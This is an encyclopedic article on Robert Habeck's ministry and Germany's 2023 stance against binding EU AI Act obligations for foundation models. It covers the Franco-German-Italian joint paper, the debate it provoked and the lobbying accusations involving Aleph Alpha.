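# Robert Habeck's opposition to heavy foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

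## Robert Habeck and the dispute over foundation models up to October 2023

Robert Habeck is a German writer and former Green politician who served as vice-chancellor and minister for economic affairs and climate action from December 2021 to May 2025. His ministry shared responsibility for Germany's position on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Late in the negotiations, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding obligations for foundation models, the large AI models on which companies build many products, and Habeck publicly defended that position. The dispute over these models had been growing since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By mid-October 2023, the negotiators had not begun to draft a compromise.

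Habeck earned a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Hamburg in 2000 with a thesis on the depiction of nature in literature. Before entering politics, he made his living as a freelance writer, co-writing six novels as well as children's books and translations of English poetry. In 2009 he entered the parliament of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state. From 2012 to 2018 he was the state's deputy minister-president and its minister for energy, agriculture and the environment, and later also for digitisation. He became co-leader of the federal Greens with Annalena Baerbock in January 2018 and held that post for four years.

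In December 2021 the Greens joined a federal coalition with Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats. Energy took up much of Habeck's first two years as economy minister, and AI regulation was a minor issue by comparison. He had to replace Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine, and in September 2022 he presented a €200 billion plan to shield companies and households from high prices.

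### Who spoke for Germany on the AI Act

Scholz's decree of 8 December 2021 on the division of work among the ministries put the Economy Ministry and the Justice Ministry jointly in charge of the AI Act negotiations until the EU talks ended. The Ministry for Digital Affairs and Transport, under the Free Democrat Volker Wissing, had the narrower job of presenting the German position to the other member states' telecommunications ministers once the government had agreed on it internally. Opposition members of parliament described this arrangement in a question to the government, citing one of its earlier answers. In its reply, *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), the government confirmed that the Economy and Justice ministries were still jointly in the lead.

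Benjamin Brake, an official from Wissing's own ministry, gave the same account while the talks were still running. He told the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November 2023 that the Economy and Justice ministries led on the AI Act and that his ministry handled the G7's work on AI, according to the meeting transcript, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023).

Habeck's ministry was therefore one of two leads, and a Free Democrat, Marco Buschmann, headed the other, the Justice Ministry. Neither could set the German position alone, so a German position on the AI Act is good evidence of what the Economy Ministry had drafted or at least accepted, but much weaker evidence of what Habeck himself thought. In the committee transcript, a Justice Ministry official helped to answer questions about biometric surveillance, while Anna Christmann, the Economy Ministry's commissioner for the digital economy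 and start-ups, answered those about foundation models. This suggests that foundation models were mostly the responsibility of Habeck's ministry, though one meeting is thin evidence.

### A law that sorted uses by risk

The Commission, the EU's executive, designed the AI Act as product regulation, with rules that depended on an AI system's intended use. The draft of 21 April 2021 banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed uses in certain listed areas, including credit scoring, law enforcement and the courts, as high-risk and attached heavy duties to them. For a few others, such as deepfakes, it required only that people be told they were dealing with AI. Most software faced no new duties.

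A company that sells a program for judging whether bank customers can repay a loan would have to set up a risk management process, identify the program's known and foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them and repeat the process for as long as the program stayed in use. Under the Commission's wording, as it appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 25 September, any judgement about whether the system complied had to take into account its "intended purpose". The procedure works because the program's purpose is known from the start.

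The developer of a foundation model trains it on broad data at large scale to produce general output, and other companies then adapt it to their own tasks. Jascha Bareis, a critic of the later German position, gives examples in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), such as spotting cancer in medical images, helping pupils to write, and scoring people who apply for credit or social aid. Under the 2021 design, the developer could argue that its model had no high-risk purpose and that it therefore had no obligations. A small firm that built a credit-scoring tool on the model would bear all the obligations, though it had never seen the training data and could not fix a fault in the model itself.

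This gap drew little attention outside the field until the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within months, millions of people were using a single model for homework, programming and legal drafting. According to the law firm CMS, regulating AI only by its intended use no longer seemed sufficient after that.

Schools were one example of the confusion. In the summer of 2023, members of the Left party asked the German government whether a school that used ChatGPT in lessons might legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a manufacturer. The government replied that, under the member states' version of the law, the school would become a provider if its specific use of ChatGPT matched one of the education entries on the high-risk list (Bundesregierung, 2023).

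### Two repairs, at different points in the chain

EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each first settles its own version. The two then negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Council settled its version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It had added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems, meaning usable products that serve many purposes, such as chatbots. If such a system might be put to a high-risk use, specific rules would apply from its conception onwards, and the Commission could later adjust the requirements through secondary legislation. The vote was unanimous, but Germany attached a statement saying the text still had room for improvement.

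The Parliament went further up the chain. Its version of 14 June 2023 contained an Article 28b addressed to the developers of foundation models themselves, before anyone had built a product on them. A developer would have to do the following before putting a model on the market:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that it could not remove
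- train only on datasets that it had checked for suitability and possible bias
- test the model throughout development for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, among other things
- keep down energy use and waste
- write technical documentation and instructions that companies further down the chain could use to meet their own duties
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

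The Parliament mentioned using independent experts as one way to do the risk work and testing, but did not require an outside audit. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound, also had to make clear to users that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

These requirements applied however the model was eventually used, and open-source developers were not exempt. Two weeks before the vote, the law firm Osborne Clarke had warned in *General purpose AI systems and foundational models* (2023) that companies would need to invest substantially in compliance.

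Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2023, later compared the two fixes in a further note, dated 28 November and under the same title as the September one. Spain said the fixes dealt with different parts of the value chain but arose from the same concerns. This understated the difference, since the choice between them determines who pays. Bareis argues that a flaw in a foundation model spreads into every application built on it, and that if the developer has no duties, the costs of compliance and liability fall on thousands of small companies and public agencies. The opposing argument, based on the logic of the law itself, is that nobody can say how risky a model is until it is used for something, so duties on the model add cost without being matched to a danger. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the eventual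 deal, describes the question as among the most contentious and most heavily lobbied of the negotiation.

### Where Berlin stood in August 2023

The German government leaned tentatively towards the second view. In the same answer to the Left party, it wrote that it did not currently regard foundation models as high-risk, because they lack the concrete purpose that could put them on the list. It thought the Council's rules for general-purpose systems already dealt with possible risks from the models' availability. It also rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI.

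The German government did not reject binding duties as such. It said it was examining requirements for generative AI, which would have to be proportionate, be workable along the value chain and not lead companies to put off developing such systems in Europe. The ministries had not yet agreed on the Parliament's copyright summary, and the government reserved its position on open-source models. It said that it was still reviewing the whole question and that the pace of the talks forced it to take positions at short notice.

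The Economy Ministry sent this answer on 25 August 2023 on behalf of the whole government. It doesn't quote Habeck, so it shows what his ministry was prepared to sign, but not his personal view. Its position was much softer than the one in the joint paper that Germany, France and Italy circulated in November.

Germany's concerns were partly industrial. Reinhard Brandl, an opposition member, told the digital committee in November that 73 per cent of large models were in the United States and 15 per cent came from China, with very few from Europe. He thought it made more sense to ask how Europe could get more models than how best to regulate the few it had.

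### The two-tier approach

During the autumn, the negotiators looked for a compromise between the Parliament's text, which placed duties on every foundation model, and the Council's, which had no rules for models as such. A two-tier approach emerged, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

Accounts of the proposal's origin differ. TIME, citing a European Parliament official, credited the Commission, which was trying to broker a deal after member states complained that the Parliament's rules were too broad. Bareis writes that the Parliament and the Spanish presidency proposed it. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission supplied the idea and the other two took it up, as often happens with trilogue compromises.

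The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) contains the fullest description of the plan. In it, an industry association and three companies critical of the plan, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha, summarised a paper that the Spanish presidency had circulated before the trilogue of 24 October. They described three tiers. All developers of foundation models would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it against benchmarks and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to let vetted outside testers red-team them. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with large numbers of registered business or private users. Because this tier applied to finished products, only the first two applied to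 models themselves.

Bareis describes the stricter regime as having two stages. Before release, red-teamers would test how well a model resisted attempts to bypass its security or manipulate its functions. After release, outside auditors would examine the model and its data for bias and other security problems. This was more than the Parliament had asked for in June, but it applied to far fewer companies. Taylor Wessing noted in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the stricter duties would mainly have affected the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. That should have appealed to a government worried about European start-ups.

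The presidency wanted to define "very capable" by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European AI Forum objected that this number is unrelated to risk and does not correlate with capability, that legislators would have to keep updating it, and that developers could easily get round it. The point about updating is sound, because algorithms improve and a developer can reach the same performance with less computation a year later. But the claim about capability goes too far. Larger training runs had fairly reliably produced more capable models across successive generations of language models, which is why the measure appealed to legislators. The signatories also wrongly associated the figure with the use of CPUs rather than GPUs, although developers train these models almost entirely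 on GPUs.

Their counter-proposal would have based developers' obligations on how open their models were. Every developer would have to document its model and test it internally. Developers who published the model with its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, while developers of closed models would also need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. Aleph Alpha was therefore endorsing binding duties for all foundation models, including its own, on the day of the October trilogue.

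### The talks in mid-October 2023

None of this had yet reached legal drafting. The first trilogue took place on 14 June, straight after the Parliament's vote, and the second on 18 July. Negotiators left the hard questions for later at both meetings, and the September note still listed foundation models among the higher-level political issues awaiting a solution, along with prohibited uses and exceptions for the police. At the third trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, the negotiators tried and failed to agree on how to classify high-risk systems.

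The Spanish presidency of the EU Council then consulted the member states from 4 to 12 October and reported to their ambassadors in Brussels, who approve the Council's negotiating mandate. In a note of 17 October, it put foundation models on the agenda for the fourth trilogue a week later, but only for political guidance. It attached a description of "potential landing zones", the areas where a deal looked possible, and asked governments for early feedback.

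Any government that disliked the direction could object at this point in the working party or among the ambassadors. It could also circulate a non-paper, an informal position paper that is not formally tabled, as Germany, France and Italy did in November. Time was short because the Parliament would dissolve for the 2024 European elections. The presidency planned to turn any understanding reached by the negotiators on 24 October into legal text, obtain a revised mandate from the ambassadors and take it into the next trilogue on 6 December.

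## The joint paper with France and Italy and Habeck's case for it, October to November 2023

On 30 October 2023, six days after the fourth trilogue, Habeck met his French and Italian counterparts, Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso, in Rome to discuss AI with industry representatives. The three ministers had first met in this format in Berlin in June, to discuss critical raw materials. The Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale* contains their joint statement, which welcomed the progress of the AI Act and called for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" that would spare companies unnecessary administrative burdens. The ministers mentioned foundation models only to support a planned European consortium that would help develop them, and did not ask for the models to be exempted.

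Habeck's own part of the statement went slightly further. He said he and his colleagues agreed that AI, "including general purpose AI", needed innovation-friendly regulation, and that under the AI Act's risk-based approach, rules should apply where specific risks arise in application. This was close to the later German position, but it did not rule out binding duties on the models themselves.

At the press conference, Habeck urged faster European decisions. He said that after a wait of three and a half years, "We will end up regulating a market that no longer exists", according to a dpa news agency report on Meta.mk. Le Maire wanted Europe to think about innovation and financing before regulation. He put AI investment in the previous year at €50 billion in the United States, €10 billion in China and €5 billion in the EU (The Peninsula, *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach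 to AI*, 2023). Habeck blamed European risk aversion. He said there were enough capital and efficient companies, but the capital often did not reach the companies.

Three days later Habeck stood in for Scholz at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Economy Ministry officials told the Bundestag digital committee that he had pressed for the leaders' summary to mention the opportunities of AI at the start. They said he had also raised open-source models, saying that openness has benefits but can create a security weakness. This security concern fits poorly with the view that risk arises only in applications, because a developer decides whether to release a model openly before anyone has built a product on it.

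### The walk-out of 10 November

On 9 November, member states objected to any regulation of foundation models in the Council's telecommunications working party, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. The next day, negotiators held a technical trilogue, a working-level meeting to prepare the text for the politicians. The Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The meeting ended two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%" that day.

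Accounts differ on who led the opposition. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, named both France and Germany. Euractiv (2023) described growing French opposition that Germany and Italy then supported. Neither account gives Habeck a personal role.

Christmann, from Habeck's ministry, explained the German position to the Bundestag committee on 15 November. She said the government wanted to separate the development of models from their application, and sought regulation of development that covered transparency and some general information. She presented this as a point of agreement with the Parliament. Listeners could have expected Germany to accept a short list of statutory transparency duties.

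### What the joint paper proposed

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on Saturday 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The paper names no minister, so its content can be attributed only to the three governments. It is still clearly linked to the Rome meeting, because it reuses the ministers' sentence about "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies" almost word for word, including the capital C.

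The governments supported comprehensive regulation of AI systems. Their central principle was that the law should cover what people do with AI "and not the technology as such", because they saw the risks in its use. They therefore proposed to separate models from general-purpose AI systems and to regulate the systems. Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would cover ChatGPT, for example, but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

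The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and wanted to rely "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk class, and the principles that the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process on AI. The governments set no end date for this arrangement, though "in the meantime" suggests it was temporary.

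The three governments' worry about untested norms had some basis. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina and a critic of the joint paper, said at a press briefing on 7 December that methods for testing and evaluating the models lagged behind the models (transcript in Science Media Center Germany, *AI Act*, 2023). But he drew the opposite conclusion and wanted legislators to use rough indicators of danger, such as the amount of computation used in training, until better tests existed.

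The governments also rejected the two-tier approach, but gave no reason in the text. According to the Reuters article *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (Rinke, 2023), one reason was that customers might trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the major, mostly American ones. This is a weak argument against a two-tier law, since a small company could voluntarily follow the stricter rules to reassure its customers.

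In place of tiers, every developer would have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The card had to contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie, and it had to address "some level of transparency and security". For the details the governments pointed to best practice among developers and gave examples:

- the number of parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts during training
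- the intended use and potential limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- red-teaming to assess security

The governments called the model cards "the mandatory element of this self-regulation". Little else was firm. An AI governance body "could" help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority "should" make suspected violations public. Publicity was thus the main pressure on developers at the start, and it might have been considerable, because the authority would name companies before anyone had established a breach.

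There would be no sanctions initially. Several things had to happen before that could change:

1. An observation period of a set length had to pass. The governments did not say how long.
2. Others had to observe and report repeated breaches of the transparency requirements.
3. The developers had to leave those breaches uncorrected.
4. An analysis and impact assessment had to identify the failures and the best way to address them.

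Even then, the governments wrote only that a sanction system "could" follow. They didn't mention breaches of the code's security provisions in this sequence, although they had said the codes would protect models against abuse.

The governments' plan therefore required developers only to disclose. A developer whose card reported poor results in bias tests would have complied without having to repair the model or keep it off the market. Bareis's complaint in Verfassungsblog that the plan amounted to lofty ethical principles without external checks is too harsh, given the compulsory cards and the possible role for a governance body, but he fairly asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, used the lawyers' term *lex imperfecta* for a rule that nobody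 can enforce against those unwilling to follow it.

Habeck's ministry defended the plan in more general terms. It told Reuters that laws and state control should address the application of AI, and that the state should not separately regulate the development of models that were not yet in use or on the market. The Parliament's text did impose duties during development, but only for models that a developer wanted to put on the market, so it affected companies that kept their models in the laboratory much less than the ministry's wording implied.

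### The reaction in Brussels

A parliament official told Euractiv that the joint paper was "a declaration of war". Voss, a Christian Democrat, publicly rejected the paper. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information obligations, which the Parliament was asking for in the law. Both sides wanted developers to disclose information about their models, but they disagreed about whether a regulator could compel them and how much more developers had to do.

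The Spanish presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. On 21 November, Table.Media predicted that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council. A blocking minority needs at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together had nearly half of the population, so they needed one more government to block the rules. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November also ended without progress on the issue.

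### Habeck's arguments and the replies

Habeck's and Wissing's ministries held the German government's annual Digital Summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November, starting two days after the joint paper went out. The Economy Ministry (BMWK) said more than 1,000 experts from the digital sector attended. At the summit, Habeck defended the distinction between the basic technology and its applications. He had made related arguments earlier in the month. In the remarks that news outlets reported, he talked about industry, risk and European independence, and hardly mentioned model cards or sanctions.

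In a podcast by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, Habeck called for "a sensible AI regulation at European level" and warned that over-regulation could produce "the best traffic regulations - but no traffic on the road". A dpa report in Qatar Tribune (2023) carried these remarks and dated the podcast to 20 November. But Bitkom (2023) had announced on 17 November that the episode was already available, so Habeck recorded it before the joint paper circulated.

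Wachter also used a car analogy, imagining a manufacturer that would sell in Europe only if it could leave out airbags and seat belts and ignore speed limits. Her version shows a weakness in Habeck's, because road traffic law covers vehicle makers as well as drivers. His comparison works as a warning against too many rules, but it doesn't justify putting them all on the user.

Whether the proposed rules would have stopped European companies from building models depends partly on the cost of compliance. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. It estimated that a top model, one trained with at least 10²⁴ floating-point operations, cost about €60 million to develop, and that complying with the Parliament's rules would add about one per cent, or roughly €600,000. A well-funded company can afford that. But the same paperwork would take a larger share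 of the budget for a cheaper model, and the estimate leaves out the effect of legal uncertainty on investors.

In Jena, Habeck used electricity as an analogy for AI. "Everything is susceptible to misuse", he said, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*, a translated German news report. People can use electricity to build electric chairs, but also to run medical devices or improve access to education. Rules on electricity itself cannot separate the harmful uses from the beneficial ones.

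This is a good argument against classing every foundation model as high-risk regardless of its use, but a much weaker one against imposing duties on developers. Electricity supply is heavily regulated in Germany, and Habeck's own ministry was responsible for energy law. Foundation models also differ from electricity because their developers' choices about training data and safeguards affect every application. Wachter compared the models to clay, whose supplier doesn't know whether a customer will make a vase or an ashtray but still has to make sure the clay isn't poisonous. She thought that having too many uses for anyone to foresee the risks was a reason to treat a technology as high-risk.

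In Jena, Matthias Spielkamp, the managing director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cited a recent study of chatbots' answers about the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. He said the chatbots had produced a lot of nonsense. Companies had already put these products on the market, and he did not think self-regulation of the basic technology was enough to address the problem. His example is only a partial objection to the joint paper, which supported keeping rules for finished systems such as chatbots. It does raise the question of who can fix the errors, since a company that runs a chatbot on another firm's model can usually filter bad answers but not retrain the model.

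Habeck also argued that Europe had to possess a technology before it could commit that technology to social values. Carla Hustedt, who headed the digital society programme at the Mercator Foundation, answered that Europe must not follow the Chinese or American path merely out of fear of being left behind. Legally, the EU could impose conditions on American models without owning one, because the AI Act was to apply to any provider that sold in the EU, wherever it had its headquarters.

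Market access gives Europe less protection if a foreign supplier or government cuts off supply, and Hacker's view of this risk was close to Habeck's. He warned that Europe was heading for a new dependency like the one on oil and gas, and that Donald Trump, if he returned to power, might threaten to withhold American models to force Europe to end aid to Ukraine. But his remedy was public money, which weaker duties for developers would not have supplied. He proposed a European research programme worth several billion euros and criticised Germany for failing to support LEAM, an initiative that needed €200 million to €300 million to build large European models.

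Habeck said regulation must not restrict Europe so much that "in the end only Elon Musk remains". Musk had founded the AI company xAI in July and had just presented its chatbot, Grok. The reasoning is familiar from other industries, where a rich company can absorb fixed compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. But the two-tier approach, which Habeck's government had just rejected, would have dealt with this by putting the heavier duties on the largest developers. Hacker used Musk to argue the opposite. Under Musk, Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation, and regulators had no means of holding the company to it. If model cards were compulsory, developers could not formally have withdrawn in this way, though with no sanctions at first they could have ignored the requirement with little consequence.

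Habeck had made the industrial argument most directly in early November, at a press conference on new funding for the German model developer Aleph Alpha. He said Europe would not have won much if it had "the best regulation but no European companies" (The Next Web, *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes*, 2023). He also called European sovereignty in AI extremely important.

Hacker pointed out that Europe had only a handful of firms developing foundation models and far more that built products on them or used other kinds of AI, for example to detect cancer. Like Bareis, he argued that self-regulation for developers would move the burden to these other firms, which would each have to deal with the same fault. He called the governments' position a *Milchmädchenrechnung*, a naive calculation that leaves out the main costs. Wachter compared their approach to fitting a filter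 in every house when the spring that feeds them contains lead.

The governments had a partial answer, because they expected the codes to ensure that information flowed along the value chain. A small firm could learn from a model card that a model performed badly on, say, medical questions and choose another, but the card would not have given it a right to a corrected model. German business was not united behind the exemption either. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, opposed over-regulation at the start of the value chain but did not want to release model developers from all responsibility. It insisted that important transparency requirements apply to foundation models as well, and that the G7 code not replace them.

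Habeck thought that building an industry would take investment as well as lighter rules. In the Bitkom podcast he said Germany had to "trigger a real wave" of venture capital so that companies and investors could find each other, and in Rome all three ministers had called for investment by state development banks. The call for investment was the least controversial part of his case. Hacker suspected that the governments' position on foundation models was meant to signal to venture capitalists that Europe stood for more than regulation. He sympathised with that aim, but would have pursued it with subsidies and safe harbours, which are technical standards that protect a company from legal trouble if it follows them.

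### Wissing's position

Wissing, the digital minister, made much the same argument. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that he told Reuters "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe is to compete at the top. In Jena he warned that if Europe signalled that it wanted to be the most strictly regulated market, development would move to places with different or lower standards. He called the agreement with France and Italy a "great success", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation*.

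On foundation models, Habeck, a Green, and Wissing, a Free Democrat, defended the same policy, and any difference between them was one of emphasis. Wissing spoke more about companies leaving Europe, while Habeck spoke more about Europe having too few of them to begin with. Even that contrast faded on 1 December, when Wissing said on the same Bitkom podcast that Europe had to master AI itself and not only import it. He cited the medicine shortages of the pandemic as a warning about dependence. He also opposed both a race to regulate and a race to deregulate, as Bitkom's *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023) records.

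## Accusations of start-up lobbying and wider criticism, November 2023 to March 2024

The joint paper came out less than two weeks after Habeck appeared beside the founder of Aleph Alpha to announce the start-up's new funding, and critics soon connected the two. Jascha Bareis wrote on Verfassungsblog on 5 December 2023 that the three governments had acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral. Taylor Wessing likewise blamed pressure from national AI companies for what it called a sudden U-turn. Bareis gave no details of contact between Aleph Alpha and the German government, but three lobby watchdogs provided some in March 2024, just before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act.

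### Aleph Alpha and its half a billion dollars

Jonas Andrulis, a former engineer at SAP and Apple, co-founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that could process and generate text and images in five languages. It aimed its products at businesses and public authorities that worried about data protection and dependence on American suppliers. Its previous funding round, in 2021, raised €23 million, according to Bloomberg's *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023).

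On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Its press release listed research funding, commitments to joint business and licences prepaid by the investors as parts of the total, but gave no figures for them (Aleph Alpha, 2023). Ten months later, *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement outside Silicon Valley* (Bergen, 2024) reported that only €110 million was equity. A foundation linked to the Schwarz Group gave €300 million as a ten-year research grant, and the rest consisted of revenue guarantees from investors. If the total was €467 million, as reported in The Star's *German AI startup, hope of Europe, cites 'existential danger'*, equity made up less than a quarter of it.

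The company was also much smaller than its publicity suggested. It had around 60 employees at the time of the deal, and Bergen reported that it sold just under €1 million of products in 2023, after projecting €5.9 million. Bareis's description of Aleph Alpha as one of the "big European AI companies" was wrong, at least by the standards of the American firms he grouped it with.

Four days after the announcement, Andrulis spoke of "existential danger" and said the company was fighting to survive. His criticism of the AI Act in January 2024 was milder. He said it risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024).

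### What the watchdogs found

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Scholz, Habeck and Wissing each attended at least one. In August, Andrulis met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, had also obtained lobby papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models.

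In a joint press release that Corporate Europe Observatory published on 12 March 2024, LobbyControl campaigner Felix Duffy said the government had "willingly opened its doors" to Aleph Alpha, and that this "led to a watering down of the rules".

Twelve meetings in six months is a lot for a company with 60 employees. But Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't break the number down by minister or subject, or say how often the same politicians met researchers, consumer groups or rival companies to discuss AI. Its only comparison is for Brussels, where 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Without a similar figure for Berlin, it is hard to judge how privileged Aleph Alpha's access was.

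Aleph Alpha gained this access without a large lobbying budget. In its lobby register entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025), it reported spending between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2023 and using about a third of one full-time post for it. It first registered on 17 August 2023, about two months into the period that the watchdogs examined. Ludwig Ensthaler, its first investor, told Bergen that after ChatGPT came out, investors and governments all wanted a part in AI, and "that attention needed a target". On this account, politicians sought out Andrulis at least as much as he sought them out. That makes the meetings less suspicious, but they were still just as useful to the company, since a minister who wants a national champion has reason to listen when that company calls a rule harmful.

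Neither of Corporate Europe Observatory's publications includes a reply from Habeck, his ministry or Aleph Alpha. The ministry had defended its policy to Reuters in November, but without addressing lobbying. On 12 December, after the negotiators reached a deal, Aleph Alpha said it had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach". That statement is hard to reconcile with lobby papers that opposed any regulation of models, but it fits the counter-proposal the company had signed with the European AI Forum in October, which would have imposed binding duties on every developer.

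### The Economy Ministry's notes of April 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory also cited an internal memo from April 2023 in which the Economy Ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because of the broad media coverage. The date and wording match BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), which the German transparency platform FragDenStaat hosts. The ministry's AI unit wrote that memo on 13 April about a planned round table and addressed it to a state secretary and a parliamentary state secretary, not to Habeck.

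The memo is less revealing than the quotation suggests. Officials were planning a 45-minute video conference on large AI models for 20 April, and they recommended a press release and social media posts afterwards to make the ministry's work visible. They wanted executives to take large models more seriously and to say what their companies were planning. They proposed inviting ten companies from the DAX, Germany's main share index, and start-ups "such as" Merantix Momentum, Lengoo and Aleph Alpha. The memo does not mention the AI Act. It shows that the ministry wanted publicity for its interest in AI, which is ordinary for a ministry.

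The guest list is better evidence for the watchdogs' complaint. The officials proposed no researchers or civil society groups, and they gave the opening talk to the German AI Association, an industry body whose members include Aleph Alpha. The ministry had also based much of its view of the market on a study that the association produced and the ministry helped to pay for. Industry therefore influenced officials' view of the problem well before the meetings the watchdogs counted.

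*KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (BMWK, 2023) is the same unit's 18 April briefing for the round table. The officials feared that Germany and Europe would become dependent on American models, and that German companies would then have to share sensitive data with foreign suppliers and find it hard to switch. The briefing put private AI investment in 2022 at $2 billion in Germany and $47 billion in the United States, and named Luminous as one of two relatively successful German models.

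The briefing mentions the AI Act once, in passing, as a reason for Europe to have its own models. The officials thought that without them, Europe would have less influence over how well models met regulatory requirements. They did not treat the law as a threat to German developers. They also advised the hosts not to bring up public funding, because it was doubtful the budget had money for it. A ministry that wants an AI industry but has little to spend on it may well find lighter rules attractive, though the officials did not draw that conclusion.

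### Other explanations for the German position

The April papers show that the ministry was worried about American dominance before the period for which the watchdogs counted Aleph Alpha's meetings. Habeck had raised large models with DAX companies on 21 February 2023. The principle that the law should regulate applications was even older, since the Commission had based its 2021 proposal on each system's intended purpose. Aleph Alpha used the same argument in its lobby papers as the German government did, but both could have taken it from the draft law.

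Domestic politics pushed in the same direction. The Free Democrats shared the lead on the AI Act through the Justice Ministry. The Christian Democrats, in opposition, also wanted "innovation-friendly" rules. Some of their members had twice written to Wissing with proposals, and in a Bundestag paper the group blamed the lack of progress on disagreement within the government. Pressure from the Free Democrats could explain the government's position, but it explains less well why Habeck defended that position so readily in public.

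However, none of these factors was new in November, so something else must explain the German government's change of position. In August it was still examining binding requirements for generative AI, and three months later it proposed self-regulation without initial sanctions. The two-tier plan and France's growing opposition were both new. Aleph Alpha was meeting ministers throughout this period, so its lobbying remains a plausible part of the explanation. But the joint paper was weaker than the counter-proposal the company had publicly supported on 24 October, so if Aleph Alpha caused the German position, it got more than it had publicly requested.

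If Germany was following France, Mistral may have mattered more than Aleph Alpha. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs with good access to President Emmanuel Macron. While in office in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation". In 2023 he helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he could "say something one week" and see the head of state announce something based on it the next. Polu did not say which announcement he meant, but Corporate Europe Observatory cites no comparable first-hand account of influence for Germany.

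Academic work has not settled the question. Haentjes's published master's thesis, *Institutionelle Rahmenbedingungen und Lobbystrategien in der KI-Regulierung* (2026), reviews several studies of lobbying on the AI Act. One, by Schyns, attributes the weakening of the rules mainly to large American companies. Haentjes cites Bareis for the influence of European companies such as Aleph Alpha, but Bareis asserts that influence without documenting it.

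Aleph Alpha probably reinforced a view that Habeck's ministry already found attractive. To show that the company caused the November position, the watchdogs would need more specific evidence, such as a draft that officials changed after hearing from Andrulis.

### Criticism of the government and of Habeck

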